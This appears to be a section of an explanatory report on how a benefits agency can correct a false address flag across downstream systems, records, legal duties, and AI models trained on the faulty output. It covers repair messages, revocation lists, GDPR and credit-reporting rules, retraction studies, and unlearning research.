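For claimant 48,213, the registry would correct the summary and send the payments system a `replace_response`. The payments system would then rerun the day 31 decision and cancel the suspension. If it had notified the housing association of the suspension, it would also send the association a `delete`, and the association would repair whatever it had done in response. Each organisation only has to know whom it exchanged messages with, so nobody needs a complete map of the chain.

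False repair messages could do a lot of damage, so each service decides whose corrections to accept. To correct an old answer, a service first sends only a short token. The recipient then contacts that service to collect the correction, which lets it check the sender's identity.

Aire has no central coordinator, partly because independent organisations may not trust one. If a coordinator waited for every service, an attacker could also easily block the repair by adding a server that never answers. Instead, each service completes its own repair immediately and queues messages for unavailable services. In one test, a code-sharing site was offline while two other services removed an attacker's changes. The site deleted the attacker's code when it came back. When the researchers left it offline, Aire eventually stopped trying to reach it and notified an administrator.

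Aire treats a refusal the same way. In another test, a spreadsheet service rejected the repairs because the sender's access had expired. The sender kept the messages and showed them to the user at the next login, and the repairs went through once the user renewed access. If a recipient refuses permanently, or has deleted the logs it needs, someone has to arrange the correction by hand.

On a question-and-answer site, Aire used 19 to 30 percent more processor capacity and stored about 6 to 9 kB per request. At that rate, the registry's 300,000 decisions would need roughly 2 to 3 GB of storage if each involved one request. After the test attack, the site reran only 105 of its 2,196 requests.

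The main obstacle is that every affected service has to run Aire, and the debt advice office, with its emailed spreadsheet, would not. A second obstacle is that Chandra and colleagues' argument that the repair messages eventually stop depends on each rerun giving the same result. A language model that words its summary differently on every rerun could keep setting off new corrections, so the registry should send a correction only when a fact in the summary has changed.

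### Notices compared with checks at reading time

A repair message is a notice that the registry sends to its readers, whereas a validity check is a query that a reader makes about the record before using it.

| | Pushed notice | Check at reading time |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A list of readers | A published status, and readers that kept the record's identifier |
| Effect on past decisions | Can prompt the reader to reopen them | None |
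| Readers the registry does not know about | Misses them | Covers them if they check |
| Common failure | The reader is offline, refuses or does nothing | The check gets no answer and the reader goes ahead anyway |

Web browsers have had trouble with that last failure. A browser can check whether a website's security certificate is still valid, but browsers have often accepted the certificate when the check got no response. An attacker who could block the check could therefore keep using a revoked certificate. If the payments system gets no response when it checks a flag, it should ignore the flag and keep paying until a clerk has reviewed the case.

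Checking records one at a time also reveals who is interested in each one. In 2025, Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of web certificates, closed its service for checking individual certificates, partly because the queries showed which websites people were visiting. It publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. The registry could likewise publish a list of withdrawn identifiers, without names, for readers to download.

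Each reader's copy of the list is only as current as its last download. By day 90, about 58 decisions a day were linked to a flag. If every reader downloaded the list weekly, up to about 400 more such decisions could be made after the withdrawal, compared with about 58 if they downloaded it daily.

The agency needs both methods. The list protects future decisions, including those of readers the agency doesn't know about, and the notices prompt known readers to reconsider what they have already done.

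### Legal duties to tell recipients

In the EU, Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name the recipients if the person asks. A false address flag is personal data, so the agency would have to tell the housing association. But Article 19 does not require the association to reconsider its decisions. Public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry do not count as recipients, so a fraud investigator might never hear of the correction.

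A correction can also fail because a source sends the removed data again, as happened in Belgium. A customer of the telephone company Telenet asked Proximus, which published directories, to stop listing his details. Proximus removed them, but Telenet then sent a routine update that did not mark the details as confidential, and Proximus's system automatically listed them again. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Proximus could be required to inform both the company that had supplied the data and the other directories that had received it. The benefits agency should therefore also check the systems that supply data to the registry. If the housing association sends back its copy of the flags, the registry could restore them as new data.

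There is little evidence on how well organisations follow Article 19. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how 764 organisations handled requests for erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the authorities, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Seventeen had concerns about missing, incomplete or outdated procedures, and half had concerns about backups. The questionnaire also covered informing recipients, but the report does not list this among its seven recurring problems, so the results do not show how often recipients hear of a correction.

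Under Article 20 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 20*), a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, importers and deployers. If the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 20 does not require the provider to tell organisations that only read the system's output, so the developer of the address checker would have to warn the benefits agency but not the housing association.

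This duty does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, it starts on the same dates as the logging duties, the first being 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act has more detailed rules for credit reports. A credit bureau that finds an item is wrong, or cannot verify it, must correct or delete the item and tell whoever supplied it. A supplier that finds an error while investigating a dispute must report it to every nationwide bureau that received the item. A bureau may restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that it is accurate, and must then tell the consumer within five business days. This last rule addresses the kind of failure that occurred at Proximus.

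The rules for notifying people who have already read a report are weaker. After a deletion, the bureau has to notify earlier readers only if the consumer asks and names them. This covers employers that received the report in the past two years and other readers from the past six months. A consumer can get a list of recent readers from the bureau, but has to know to ask for it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for enforcing the Act, found in a 2012 study of 1,001 consumers that about one in five had an error in a report that a bureau corrected after a dispute. In a follow-up of 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, 84 still believed that their report contained an error. The studies examined the accuracy of the bureaus' files, but not whether lenders reconsidered decisions based on inaccurate ones.

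### What happens after a scientific paper is retracted

Scientific papers provide better evidence, because anyone can see which later papers cite a study. In 2021, Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a study after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4 percent) mentioned the retraction. Schneider and colleagues had earlier tracked citations of a trial of omega-3 fatty acids that a journal retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations whose wording they could check, 107 did not mention the retraction.

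A general notice may not reach the people who need it, and in one study writing to them directly did not work well either. Avenell and colleagues found 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines that cited retracted trials. They emailed the authors up to three times, sometimes copying the editor. About half of the authors replied, but a year later only nine of the 88 publications had a published notice about the problem. Authors were no more likely to act when the retraction probably changed their findings.

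A paper can cite a retracted result without relying on it, although Xu and colleagues' recalculations show that removing retracted trials can change conclusions. The email trial was fairly small, but its recipients were experts who had received a specific warning about a named source, which is more than many readers of a registry would get. The benefits agency should expect many of its notices to go unanswered. It should set a deadline for replies, ask what each recipient changed, and telephone those who do not answer.

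The reference manager Zotero also compares a user's library with a database of retractions and warns the user when they try to cite a retracted paper. The warning appears even if the user saved the paper years before the retraction, as long as Zotero can identify it. A spreadsheet of case summaries could have the same protection if each row kept its identifier.

### Models trained on the faulty output

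A correction notice cannot remove what a model has already learned from a faulty record. Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete both models and the data used to train them. In 2023, the FTC required the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the photos it had collected for its facial recognition system, along with any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

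The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the faulty data. This removes the data's influence if the agency excludes all of it and starts from a clean model. The agency should also leave out everything a faulty teacher model wrote, even text that looks harmless, because a model trained on that text can still pick up the teacher's traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

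O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested how well the effects of removing material from training data last. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of such text. The experiment concerned knowledge, whereas the benefits agency wants to remove a habit of mentioning unconfirmed addresses.

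Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a design called SISA that reduces this work by dividing the training data into separate shards and training a model on each. The system combines the models' answers by vote. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a copy saved before training reached that example. For two simple datasets, this was 4.6 and 2.5 times as fast as retraining everything.

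The benefit depends on where the faulty examples are. Suppose the agency spreads 1,000,000 summaries at random over 20 shards. If one summary is faulty, it has to retrain one model, on 5 percent of the data. But if the 2,000 summaries about flagged people are faulty, every shard would hold about 100 of them, and the agency would have to retrain all 20 models. If it had used provenance to keep every summary made from a flag in the same shard, it would have to retrain only one. Voting also works better for a yes-or-no question, such as whether two addresses match, than for writing a summary.

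Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished model, for example by training it to perform worse on the unwanted examples while preserving its other abilities. Recent experiments give good reason to doubt that this removes the influence completely:

- Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn certain examples, which reduced their accuracy on those examples to about 50 percent. Further training on only the examples they were meant to keep brought it back to nearly 100 percent. A model retrained from scratch without the unwanted examples stayed at 50 percent.
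- Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that language models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, under methods designed to preserve their other abilities. After the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in four bits, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent.
- Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) tried several unlearning methods on models trained with deliberately corrupted data. The methods failed to remove the effects, even with a fairly large computing budget.

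The third result is closest to the agency's problem, because false flags are also corrupted data. The first two show that a model can pass a test on the day of the correction and fail it after a routine update.

A combination of methods may work better. Lee and colleagues (2025) made a model unlearn something, added random noise to a copy of its weights, and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on clean data, and needed only 60 to 80 percent as much computing. Until someone shows the same result for faults in larger models, the agency should retrain a summary model that affects people's payments. In the meantime, the agency can go back to a version from before the faulty data, if it kept one.

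### Checking that the correction is complete

The agency cannot tell from the number of notices it has sent what its readers now hold. The EDPB recommends that organisations verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it. The agency could use these checks for the flags.

| Check | What the agency does | Sign that the correction is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Compares the replies with the readers in the forward trace | A reader has not answered, or reports receiving the notice but changing nothing |
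| Ordinary queries | Asks each system a routine question about people who had a flag | The flag, or a summary based on it, comes back as valid |
| Later decisions | Searches the read sets from after day 95 for withdrawn versions | Any decision used one |
| Imports | Repeats the queries after the next scheduled exchange of data | A flag has returned from someone else's copy |
| Backups | Restores an old backup on a test system | The flags load as valid |
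| Trained models | Tests each corrected model again after further training and compression | The fault returns |

The queries should use the same route as a caseworker or a decision system. An administrator's screen may show that a flag has been withdrawn while an ordinary search still returns it without that status, as happened with Zep. If an AI agent runs the checks, it should compare the results with a separate list of withdrawn identifiers, because it could repeat the error if it relies only on the store it is checking, as the reviewing agents did.

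A sample is enough for a first estimate. If the agency looks up a random 300 of the 2,000 flags in one reader's system and none comes back as valid, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the 2,000 would. Up to about 20 flags could still come back as valid, so if the reader makes decisions about payments or housing, the agency should have that reader check all 2,000.

The backup test matters because editing old backups may be impractical. The EDPB advises organisations in that position to record erasure requests and reapply them to any system they restore. The registry should likewise use its list of withdrawn flags to correct the restored data before any other system can read it.

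Some readers will never confirm the correction. The debt advice office may have lost the spreadsheet, and nobody knows which caseworkers copied a summary by hand. The agency should keep these cases open, record who is responsible for each one and when they last tried to resolve it, and tell the people who were falsely flagged which organisations may still hold the flag.
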